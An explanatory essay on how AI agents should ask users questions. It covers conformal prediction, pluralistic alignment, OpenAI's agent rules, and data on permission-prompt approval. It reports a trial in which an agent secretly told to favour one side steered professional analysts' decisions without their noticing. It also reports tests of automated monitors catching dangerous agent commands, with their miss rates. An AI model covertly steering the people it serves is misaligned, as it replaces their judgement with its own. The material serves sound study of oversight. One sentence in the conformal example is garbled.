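An agent that offers a list has to decide where to cut it off. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past cases to set the cutoff, so that the list contains what the user wants with a chosen frequency, called the coverage. For 90% coverage it works as follows:

1. Collect past cases in which the agent gave each option a probability and later learned what the user wanted. Suppose there are 99.
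2. Give each case an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the agent gave to the option the user wanted. If the agent had put 70% on that option, the score is 0.3.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. With N cases, take the one at position 0.9 × (N + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases, this is the 90th smallest.
4. In a new case, show every option whose error score would be no higher than that.

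If the 90th smallest score is 0.8, the agent shows every option it gives a probability of at least 20%. If the options have probabilities of 45%, 35%, 15% and 5%, it shows the first two, archiving everything and deleting everything.

The method works because a new case from the same source is equally likely to have any rank when all 100 cases are ordered by error score. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of scoring no higher than the 90th smallest past score. This holds even if the agent's probabilities are inaccurate. If the agent often gives a low probability to what people want, the past error scores will be high, and the lists will be longer to compensate.

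A simpler method is to list options from most to least likely until their probabilities add up to 90%. In this example the agent would show three options, because the top two reach only 80%. This gives 90% coverage only if the probabilities are well calibrated, and an overconfident agent will make its lists too short.

The 90% is an average over all cases. If 80 folders in 100 are easy, a list that contains the right option for 97.5% of the easy folders and only 60% of the hard ones still reaches 90% overall. With a sample of only 99 past cases, the true coverage can also easily be three points above or below the target.

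Conformal prediction also doesn't account for how much harm leaving out an option does. Only 3 people in 100 want the folder with personal data deleted, so a 20% cutoff leaves archiving as the only option. The agent would then archive the folder without asking, even though the question was worth asking. A designer can require higher coverage for such folders, but 99 past cases support at most 99%. For 99.5%, the agent needs at least 199 cases, and with fewer it has to show every option.

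### Robots that ask for help

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied this method to robots that plan with a language model, in a system called KnowNo. In one example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter.

The language model first writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step to take, and its probabilities for the letters A to E serve as its confidence in each step. The method uses letters because a model usually gives a long sentence a lower probability than a short one with the same meaning. If exactly one option passes the cutoff, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose from the options that passed.

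The researchers set the cutoff using 400 example scenarios, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. For tasks with several steps, they scored each example by the step where the model had the least confidence in the correct action. If its confidence in the correct actions was 70%, 30% and 60%, the example scored 30%. The guarantee then applies to the whole task, which avoids the problem Lin and colleagues found with calibrating each step separately.

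In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, with information about only some of them. Ren and colleagues aimed for 75% success and ran 50 trials with each method that asked for help. They tuned the simple method, which adds up probabilities, to plan as well as KnowNo in simulation.

| | KnowNo | Adding up probabilities | Never asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct plan | 76% | 76% | 41% |
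| Task completed | 74% | 72% | 38% |
| Average number of options left | 1.72 | 2.04 | – |
| Steps with a question | 58% | 72% | 0% |
| Trials with at least one question | 92% | 100% | 0% |

KnowNo reached its target with fewer questions, but the robot still needed help in nearly every trial to finish three quarters of the tasks. Conformal prediction can keep a model from asking more often than its uncertainty requires, but it can't reduce that uncertainty.

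The same pattern held for a mobile robot in an office kitchen. KnowNo asked for help in 67% of cases and the simple method in 81%, with equally good plans. The robot completed 76% of its tasks with KnowNo and 51% without any help. KnowNo's plans were correct 87% of the time, above the 85% target, but the guarantee covers only the choice of plan, and the robot sometimes failed to carry out a correct one.

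Ren and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5, which tended to pick options D and E whatever they contained. Its plans still met the 85% target because the system asked for help in 86% of cases. With conformal prediction, a system with a weaker model interrupts the user more often instead of making more mistakes.

The guarantee holds only if people answer correctly and new cases resemble the ones used to set the cutoff. If people chose wrongly one time in ten when the kitchen robot asked, its success rate could fall by up to 7 percentage points. An agent calibrated on a marketing team's folders has no guarantee at a law firm.

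### Lists that a person and an AI build together

The model generates all of KnowNo's options. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), the person first lists the answers they consider plausible, and the AI then removes some and adds others. The designer sets a maximum for how often the AI removes a right answer the person listed, and a minimum for how often it adds one the person missed.

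Noorani and colleagues proved that the shortest lists within these limits come from two cutoffs, one for the person's answers and one for all others. For example, the AI might keep any of the person's answers that it gives a probability of at least 5%, and add any other answer that it gives at least 30%. Suppose a doctor lists appendicitis and a kidney stone, and the AI gives appendicitis 50%, a kidney stone 4% and a bowel infection 38%. The final list is then appendicitis and a bowel infection. In tests on images, numerical predictions and medical diagnoses, the researchers could set the limits so that joint lists contained the right answer more often than lists from the person or the AI alone, were shorter, or both.

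The method has to set its cutoff for adding answers using past cases in which the person missed the right answer, and good experts produce few such cases. If the designer wants the AI to recover 90% of these misses, the method needs at least nine examples. With fewer, it adds every possible answer.

People also change how they write their lists once they know what the AI is good at, which makes past cases poor predictors of new ones. The researchers therefore adjust the cutoffs after every case. With a target of one miss in ten and a step size of 0.05, a miss loosens the cutoff by 0.045 and a success tightens it by 0.005, so these changes cancel out when there are nine successes for every miss.

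*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to conversations with several rounds. Users can decide what the AI must protect, such as any answer they have named once, or only one they have kept for two rounds in a row. In an experiment with picture puzzles, tightening or loosening the limits changed people's accuracy in predictable ways.

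Both methods depend on eventually finding out the right answer, which a hospital often does but an agent may not. A team lead who wanted the files deleted may accept an archive instead without saying so, and the agent would then record a success. The AI's additions are also less useful for preferences than for diagnoses, since people rarely need to be told what they want. They help when the user hasn't thought of an option, such as deleting only the duplicates.

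### Contested questions

The team lead's answer settles what to do with their own files, but reasonable people will go on disagreeing about whether voting should be compulsory, whatever one user says.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways for a model to respect such differences:

- Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it.
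- Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a particular population would.

When a user asks about compulsory voting, the agent can usefully ask what the answer is for. A user who wants to think about the issue needs the range of arguments, while one who has to give a speech in favour needs a faithful version of that side. A researcher trying out a survey needs answers in roughly the proportions real respondents would give. The agent shouldn't ask which side the user is on and then agree with it. OpenAI tells its models not to change their stance just to match the user's.

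Sorensen and colleagues warn that presenting a range of answers can create false balance, in which a fringe view appears equal to a well-supported one. They suggest stating how much support each answer has, but note that language models struggle to do this. Producing the range has become easier. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to do it, whereas an earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another to merge their answers.

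Not all of these approaches work as well for actions as for answers. An agent can describe both archiving and deleting a file, but it can do only one. Choosing actions in proportion to the population's preferences makes the agent less useful to its users. If 60% want the file archived and the agent archives at random 60% of the time, it matches the user in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases, compared with 60% if it always archives. Sorensen and colleagues recommend this distributional approach mainly for modelling a population's views, and note that randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

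Steering fits agents best, but somebody has to specify the perspective, and at work that may be the organisation. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) argues that training on pooled preferences may give a model one consensus set of values when organisations legitimately differ. It also reports that, in one field, models made about equally accurate decisions despite differing greatly in how closely they followed an organisation's way of deciding, so checking the decisions alone would have missed the difference. For example, if one agent archives because of a retention rule and another archives out of habit, their decisions will differ only once the rule changes.

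### People who did not give the instruction

Much of what an agent does for its user affects other people. Mirsky and colleagues describe a personal assistant that organises someone's busy week. It may be fine for the assistant to move a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting. The people it schedules with have their own preferences, and some may exaggerate their constraints to get a better slot. The assistant also has to decide how much of its user's private life to reveal while it negotiates.

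If the user says "Thursday at eight", the agent knows what the user wants, but a colleague may have to miss the school run. Mirsky and colleagues point out that combining people's positions into one recommendation can hide whose priorities won, as "Thursday at eight suits the group best" does. If the agent instead says "Thursday at eight suits four of you, but one person would have to arrive late", the user can see the conflict and decide whether to accept it.

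Asking everyone affected is complicated because contacting people has consequences of its own. In OpenAI's example of a user having difficulties with a peer, the assistant can suggest ways to approach the peer but must never message the peer on its own initiative. For shared files, the agent could ask the team lead for permission to post a notice and wait a week before deleting anything. If the team lead refuses and colleagues would lose their work, the agent should hand the decision to someone with authority over the whole folder, or decline to delete the files.

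A reversible default needs more care here too. The team lead gets the report and can undo the archive, but the report doesn't reach a colleague who can't find a contract an hour before a meeting. The agent can avoid this problem by sharing its report with everyone who uses the folder, once the team lead agrees.

### The argument from scale

A human assistant who always archives will frustrate a few people, but a model makes the same choice for millions of users. If it follows a 55% majority on every question, it overrides the other 45% of its users each time, and they may find that other assistants do the same.

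The majority rule still makes fewer mistakes than copying the population's proportions, but the objection is about who those mistakes affect. Over 20 such decisions, if different people are in the minority each time, each person gets their way about 11 times. If the same people are always in the minority, 45% of users never get their way and the rest always do. Preferences often cluster, for example by profession or culture, so actual cases will usually fall between these extremes. Sorensen and colleagues also cite evidence that outcomes become less fair when many decision makers rely on the same algorithm.

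A trained assistant may not even follow the majority. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, review work showing that training on human preferences acts as a voting rule, most notably the Borda count, even when designers mean to stay neutral. Under the Borda count, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Suppose 55 people rank archiving first, deleting second and leaving the files alone last, while 45 rank deleting first, leaving second and archiving last. Archiving gets 110 points, deleting 145 and leaving 45, so deleting wins even though 55 of the 100 people would rather archive.

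People can delegate only what is theirs to decide, and they need some idea of what the agent will do. These conditions weaken the objection that a string of questions overrides a user's right to delegate when they have said "sort it out, I don't mind how". Delegating also doesn't make the user solely responsible. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* discusses a mistake by an agent with authority to buy things. The user could have withheld that authority, and the company that deployed the agent could have made it get approval first.

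Another reply is that the developer has to set some policy, because always asking is a policy too. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, so designers can choose how often it asks, however capable it is. An and Du's findings strengthen this reply. If a developer doesn't choose a rule, training will produce one that nobody has examined.

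A common default also makes the agent more predictable. If everyone in a company knows that the agent archives old files, they know where to find them. OpenAI similarly favors writing defaults down because models that work everything out from general principles are less predictable. Users in the minority who know the default can replace it with one standing instruction, such as "delete my old files".

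These replies answer most of the objection in the team folder case, provided the agent reports what it did and remembers corrections. They are much weaker where users can't see the default. For example, someone reading an agent's summary of a political dispute can't correct the omission of a view they have never heard of. OpenAI recognises this danger and tells its models not to avoid topics in ways that, "if repeated at scale", could shut some viewpoints out of public life.

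### OpenAI's published rules

OpenAI tells its models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. They should first look for the answer in the context, in files or on the web, and ask only if they are still unsure. Instead of asking a trivial question, they should state an assumption that the user can correct. OpenAI also tells them to assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want. This is close to following the majority, but the user's instructions always override it.

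The rules for agents are stricter. If the user's goals are unclear, the agent should minimize the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. It should ask before any potentially harmful action if the user may have made a mistake, such as leaving out "not", or if an instruction may have come from somebody else, as when the user pastes text from a web page.

OpenAI gives these rules different ranks. The advice on clarifying questions is a guideline, which developers and users can override even implicitly. The rules on side effects and on staying within an agreed scope are "root" rules, which nobody can override in a conversation. A user can therefore stop an agent from asking about the style of a report, but can't remove its duty to limit irreversible side effects.

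The agreed scope is meant to replace many small questions with one. It covers what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must pause. In OpenAI's example, a user asks an assistant to arrange a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant sends one summary with the dates, a $4,000 budget and its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, and asks for corrections. OpenAI warns against making the scope so narrow that users have to confirm trivial actions, because they may get into the habit of approving everything.

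Some agents have nobody to ask. In an example from OpenAI, a developer asks for code to be translated into JavaScript and requires only code in return, because another program will run it. A question about where the code will run would break that program, so the assistant assumes a common environment and states the assumption in a code comment.

OpenAI added the rules on scope and side effects in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The rules described here are from the October 2025 version, and the notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions mention no change to them. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI still expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world.

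The rules leave room for judgement and can conflict. An agent should announce an action that the request logically requires, but needn't wait for approval. It should seek confirmation for actions the request doesn't clearly imply. In one of OpenAI's examples, however, a user explicitly asks the assistant to delete promotional emails from the last six months and unsubscribe from unread newsletters. The recommended response is to offer to archive the emails instead, show a list of the newsletters before unsubscribing, and ask whether that sounds right.

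The list is easy to defend because the agent has to guess which newsletters the user doesn't read. But the user has already said they want the emails deleted, so asking about that is worth the interruption only if people who say "delete" often regret it, or if the agent is likely to mistake a receipt for an advertisement. The agent could protect against both without asking by moving the emails to a folder that empties after a month and telling the user.

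## Wording and timing the question

An agent may be right to ask about the team folder and still learn little from the answer. If it writes "I'd suggest deleting these, shall I?", the team lead may agree without thinking about it. If it asks after sorting half the files for deletion, the answer may come too late to save much work.

### An agent that argues for one side

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (Anthropic, October 2026), tested that assumption in a randomized trial.

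They gave 50 professional analysts data about a fictional farming cooperative. Each analyst had to estimate how much an advisory service raised farms' productivity, and then recommend rolling the service out or discontinuing it. The analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, running on the model Claude Opus 4.8. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, but it hadn't defined productivity, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), an article in Chinese. The analysts therefore had to make four decisions on the way to an estimate:

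| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Changes before and after enrolling | Direct comparison with statistical adjustments |
| Which farms to assess | Enrolled farms | All member farms |
| How to weight the farms | Equally | By production |

Both options in every row are defensible, and each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

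For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would lean towards, and another set its lean on the final recommendation. Hidden instructions gave the agent its side and required it to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other side. The analysts didn't know about any of this.

On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. An analyst was therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if the agent favoured it than if the agent favoured the alternative. If no analyst chose an option only because the agent favoured the other one, then in 72% of these decisions the analyst would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way.

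Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article in German. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article in Chinese, reports that none of experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI reliably changed the agent's influence.

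The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a weaker effect. It moved the analysts' choice by 17 points (p = 0.069), but a gap at least this large would appear in about 7% of such trials even if the lean had no effect. Analysts also seemed more willing to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate if the agent favoured it, but that 23-point difference could be chance too (p = 0.110).

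The agent influenced the recommendation mainly through the earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues used only the four coin flips for those decisions to predict whether an analyst would recommend rolling out or discontinuing the service. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions correctly, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent at all. The Transmitter describes a similar result from before such agents existed. When researchers manipulated the prices on property listings, the listed price swayed estate agents as much as it swayed students. The students admitted this, while the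 estate agents mostly denied it.

The order in which the agent and the analyst gave their views probably mattered. In 77% of decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. In anchoring, the first number or proposal people hear pulls their later judgements towards it.

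The trial has several limits. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. That can hardly explain an effect of 72 points, but it calls for extra caution about the borderline results. They used a single task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but not the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis.

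The researchers also instructed the agent to take a side, which a designer wouldn't normally do. But an agent without that instruction chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so ordinary agents have leans too, though they may argue for them less persistently. If many teams use the same model, its lean could make them appear to have reached the same choice independently.

The main uncertainty for an agent asking about a shared folder is whether people's preferences are as easy to sway as their views on how to weight farms. A team lead presumably has firmer views on the team's own files.

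### What a leading question costs

If the agent's own leaning determines the person's answer, the agent has interrupted them without getting their judgement. It then treats its own opinion as the user's decision.

In one version of the team folder example, people split 60–40 in favour of archiving, either mistake wastes 60 minutes, and a question takes 2 minutes. We assume that 72% of people go along with whatever the question recommends, as in the trial, and that the rest say what they want.

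| What the agent does | Users out of 100 who get the wrong result | Average minutes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Archives without asking | 40 | 24 |
| Asks a neutral question | 0 | 2 |
| Asks and recommends archiving | 29 | 19 |
| Asks and recommends deleting | 43 | 28 |

Recommending deletion is worse than not asking, because many people who would have kept their files agree to delete them. Even if only 20% of people followed the agent's recommendation, it would raise the average loss from 2 minutes to about 7 or 9.

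The table counts it as a mistake whenever someone follows the recommendation against their earlier preference. That is too harsh if the agent gave them a good reason to change their mind. The researchers could not tell whether analysts in the trial were persuaded or just went along, and the agent's arguments were honest. But both options were defensible and the agent's side was chosen by coin flip, so the analysts had no better reason to end up on that side than on the other.

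### Asking without steering

According to KIberblick, Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest as remedies that the agent give the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view before giving its own. A simpler remedy is to list the options without recommending one. Their trial tested none of these, because every analyst worked with an agent that leaned one way, but it offers indirect evidence about all three.

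An agent can remove the most obvious pressure by leaving out its recommendation. But an agent that picks the same options in 91% of runs may still show its preference in how it words or orders them. For example, "remove the clutter" and "lose the files permanently" can describe the same deletion. The agent should use plain verbs and give the same kind of information about each option, such as what happens to the files and how hard the choice is to reverse.

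If the agent asks for the user's view first, it at least hears an answer it hasn't influenced. Analysts who had taken a side gave way to an opposing agent 60% of the time, compared with 86% for all decisions, which suggests that having a view offers some protection. But they weren't assigned to take a side, so they may have been more opinionated or had better reasons. Since 60% is still high, an agent that asks for the user's view and then argues against it may lose most of the benefit of asking. It would do better to accept the answer unless the user seems to have missed a fact, in which case it should state the fact and let the user decide again.

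This remedy helps less when someone has no view yet and needs reasons on both sides. In the trial, the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, suggests requiring this explanation in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that a coding agent reads. However, arguments for both sides take longer to read, and the agent may write a weaker case for the option it is less likely to choose. A designer can check for this by having separate runs each argue for one option, then comparing those arguments with the agent's originals.

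A designer can also use the trial's method to test the wording of a question. Half of the users see a version that mentions archiving first, the other half see one that mentions deleting first, and the designer compares their answers. If the answers differ between versions, they partly reflect the wording. The test needs about 100 users per version to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points, so it suits questions that an agent asks often.

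### When the user wants a recommendation

Users often want a recommendation. A team lead in a meeting may prefer "I'd archive these, is that all right?" to a balanced list, and a user who hires an expert would be annoyed to get only a neutral description of the choices. If the agent knows that a method will give misleading results, it would do the user a disservice by keeping quiet to avoid influencing them.

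The trial gives this reply some indirect support. Fifty analysts used the agent and 11 worked without it. IT之家 reports that serious flaws in method or code appeared in 55% of the analyses done without the agent and 6% of those done with it, and that the median time was 90 minutes without it and 65 with it. But the analysts chose whether to use the agent, and 55% of 11 is only about six people. The comparison also covers all of the agent's help, most of which didn't involve recommending one defensible option over another.

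Whether an agent should recommend an option when it asks should depend on who knows more about the point in question. The agent may well know more than its user about which statistical method suits the data, so it should say which it would choose and give the strongest reason for choosing otherwise. But it knows less than the user about what the user wants, so a recommendation on that point is mostly a guess and makes the user's answer less informative.

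Many decisions involve both. The agent can give the facts with the question and hold back its recommendation until the user has answered or asked for it. If the user says "you choose", the agent should choose and record that the user delegated the decision. KIberblick reports a related warning from the researchers that organisations treat a signature under a recommendation as evidence of independent judgement, but it is weaker evidence when an agent has shaped the choices.

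### A poor and a good question

Here is a poor question for the version of the team folder in which either mistake wastes an hour:

> I recommend deleting the 412 stale items in the team folder to reduce clutter. OK to proceed?

The question recommends an option before the team lead has considered any, and the words "stale" and "clutter" also favor that option. It doesn't mention that deletion is permanent. Because it is a permission prompt, the team lead could answer no without saying what the agent should do instead.

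A better question would be:

> You asked me to sort out the old files in the team folder. Nobody has opened 412 of them for two years, and 130 of those are duplicates. What should I do with the 412?
>
> - Archive them all with the outside storage company, which would take about an hour to reverse.
> - Delete them all permanently. Replacing anything the team still needs would take about an hour.
> - Delete the duplicates and archive the rest.
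> - Leave them alone, or something else.
>
> I haven't moved or deleted anything. I'll check the list of duplicates while I wait.

The team lead can answer the open question straight away or use the list. Each of the two main options comes with its consequence, in similar words. The agent knows there are 130 duplicates, which the team lead probably doesn't, and that figure makes the third option possible. The team lead can see from the last lines that nothing will go wrong if the answer waits until after the meeting.

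This version takes perhaps half a minute to read, which is reasonable when a mistake wastes an hour.

If the team lead replies "What would you do?", the agent might write, "I'd delete the duplicates and archive the rest, because someone may need an old contract. The main reason to delete everything would be a promise to remove personal data." The agent is making a recommendation, but the team lead asked for one and can see the main reason against it.

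### When in a task to ask

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of an answer changes as an agent works. They used 84 versions of tasks from which other researchers had removed the goal, the source of the data, a constraint or background knowledge. Gulati's team then supplied the missing information at a fixed point, in messages such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents couldn't ask for it, so the experiment separates the value of an answer from the skill of noticing that one is needed.

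The tasks came from MCP-Atlas (short jobs with software tools), TheAgentCompany (office work at a simulated company) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software). The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, plus DeepSeek V3.2 on the short jobs only. Newer models have since replaced them.

The researchers ran each task with full instructions, with the information missing throughout, and with the information arriving after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions a fully informed agent needed. Every model had three tries in each condition, for more than 6,000 runs in total. The scores below are the share of cases in which at least one of the three tries succeeded.

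| Missing information | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short jobs | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Data source, short jobs | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, software repair | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Data source, software repair | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
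| Constraint, software repair | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

In short jobs, an agent is 10% of the way through after its first action or two. Learning the goal at that point recovered 95% of the loss from not knowing it. Learning it at 30% recovered a quarter of the loss, and by 70% it recovered nothing. In one of these jobs, a user asked for data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. The user wanted CSV, a plain table, but without more detail the models produced JSON, a format meant for programs. At the halfway point, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions to switch. At 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

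Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a simple bound. Let V(0) be the value of an answer at the start, and let C(t) be the share of the actions taken by time t that depend on the missing information. If the agent can't undo those actions, the value left at time t is

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t)).

If an answer was worth 24 minutes at the start and 75% of the agent's actions have depended on a guess, the answer is now worth at most 6 minutes. Agents can sometimes find missing data sources themselves, for example by listing the tables in a database until they reach the customer records, but they can't find the user's goal that way.

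The bound is less useful when the agent can undo its work. In software repair, learning the goal 90% of the way through still recovered about two thirds of the loss, probably because an agent can rewrite code. These results contradict the claim in the paper's summary that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. The paper also describes information about data sources as valuable until about halfway, but on short jobs this information recovered only an eighth of the loss at both 30% and 50%. Each row is based on 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so differences of 0.1 can easily be due to chance.

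On the office tasks, agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions, and the timing of goal information made no clear difference to their success rate. Late information still wasted work. Of the actions taken before the message, the share that a fully informed agent wouldn't have taken rose from 0% when the message came at 10% to 22% when it came at 90%.

To find out when models ask questions on their own, the researchers ran 300 more sessions on office tasks, 100 for each of three models. They gave the models a tool for asking questions and told them that important information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, and its first question came halfway through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

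Gulati and colleagues conclude that models ask about goals too late. This is plausible, but the evidence that these questions must come early is mostly from the short jobs, and they observed the models' questions only on office tasks. They also say GPT-5.2 asks too often, but it asked in half of the sessions, and every task in them lacked some information, so that isn't obviously too much.

The agent should first look through the files in the team folder, since that takes little time and may answer the question. Then, before moving anything, it should ask whether to archive or delete. Questions that affect only the last steps, such as what to call the archive, can wait.

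### Asking several questions together

Some decisions come up only during the work. *The Decision Packet* (2026) is a developer's account of an agent that checked several websites for broken links. The agent fixed the obvious ones, but 14 needed a decision, such as whether to redirect an old address or retire it. It asked about them one at a time and stopped work after each question. Each time, the developer had to work out again which page the question was about and what the alternatives were.

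Batching means collecting such questions and asking them together. Suppose each question takes a person 2 minutes, with 1.5 minutes spent leaving and returning to other work and half a minute spent answering. Fourteen separate questions then take 28 minutes. Asked in one batch, they take 8.5 minutes, with 1.5 for the interruption and 7 for the answers.

The developer's solution is a web page with one row for each decision. Each row gives the agent's recommendation, the evidence, what happens if the user accepts or rejects it, and space for a note. The page marks the recommendation but doesn't select it in advance, because otherwise a page that nobody had read would look like a complete set of decisions. The trial suggests that a marked recommendation could still sway many answers.

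The main risk of batching is that users answer without much thought. The page has a button that accepts every remaining recommendation at once. In one made-up example, a user filters a list of software upgrades to show only the routine ones and presses the button. The button also accepts the hidden rows, including an upgrade to a payments service that should stay unchanged during a freeze. The page records which answers came from the button, but it can't record whether anyone read the rows.

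Poor wording also does more damage when questions are batched. One developer at first left a page of 15 questions unanswered because the agent had filled it with internal codes and jargon. Once the page was rewritten in plain language, the developer answered all 15 in one sitting. This is one person's experience, and it doesn't show how careful the answers were.

A designer also has to decide how long the agent may wait before asking a question. An agent that saves its question about the goal until it has ten others may do most of the work on a wrong guess. The agent should ask everything it can foresee at the start, and batch later questions only if it can keep working usefully without the answers. If one answer could make other questions irrelevant, the agent should ask that question first. For example, it should ask a team lead whether to delete everything or archive it before asking what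 to name the archive.

An agent should not put very high-stakes questions in a long batch. Asking about the folder with personal data is worthwhile only if answers are right more than about 97% of the time, and a user working through a long list may not be careful enough to reach that accuracy.

Answers to a batch may also arrive hours later, after the facts have changed. The developer's page gives each set of questions a digital fingerprint, and the program that records the answers rejects them if the questions have changed since. An agent with permission to delete 412 files should likewise check that they are still the same files, and ask again if a colleague has started using some of them.

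## What over-asking costs in deployed agents

Companies that run coding agents can count how often their agents stop and what users do next. Most of the published figures measure permission prompts and give little information about clarifying questions, which the products handle separately. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, can switch off nearly all permission prompts, but no mode automatically approves the tool the agent uses to ask questions.

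### Prompts that users nearly always approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). They reject 39% of plans, in which the agent describes how it intends to do a whole task before it starts.

*Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports almost the same approval rate for Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Over one week, Kiro's command-line version asked for permission before 15.8% of tool calls, such as running a command or editing a file. Users approved 97.1% of these requests. For every 1,000 tool calls, they answered 158 prompts and refused fewer than five.

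Many users avoid the prompts. They started 13.4% of Kiro sessions with all tools trusted and 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission checks bypassed. The approval rates therefore leave out many of the people who find prompts most annoying.

Both companies published these figures while promoting a feature that replaces prompts. But an independent survey also suggests that people often approve actions without looking closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside tools.

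People who reviewed code carefully weren't clearly more careful when approving the agent's actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the people who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action this way, compared with 43% of those who didn't.

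These habits are self-reported, and approving a familiar, low-risk command without studying it can be sensible. The researchers also discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people finished too quickly.

### A study with planted commands

An approval rate can't show whether people are paying attention, because most commands are harmless and should be approved. To measure attention, a researcher needs prompts that people should refuse.

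Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of its automated check, a language model that reviews an agent's actions in place of the user.

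| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the automated check caught 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose from a bad command, so they may have been less careful than people at work. The drop from 17% to 5% looks like growing inattention, but it may partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts. Someone who approves everything without reading gets through prompts faster, so careless testers may have been more common in that group.

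The 89% is also hard to judge without knowing how often the check blocks harmless actions, since a check that blocked everything would catch 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports tests of an earlier version from March 2026. That version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents, and missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. With 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%.

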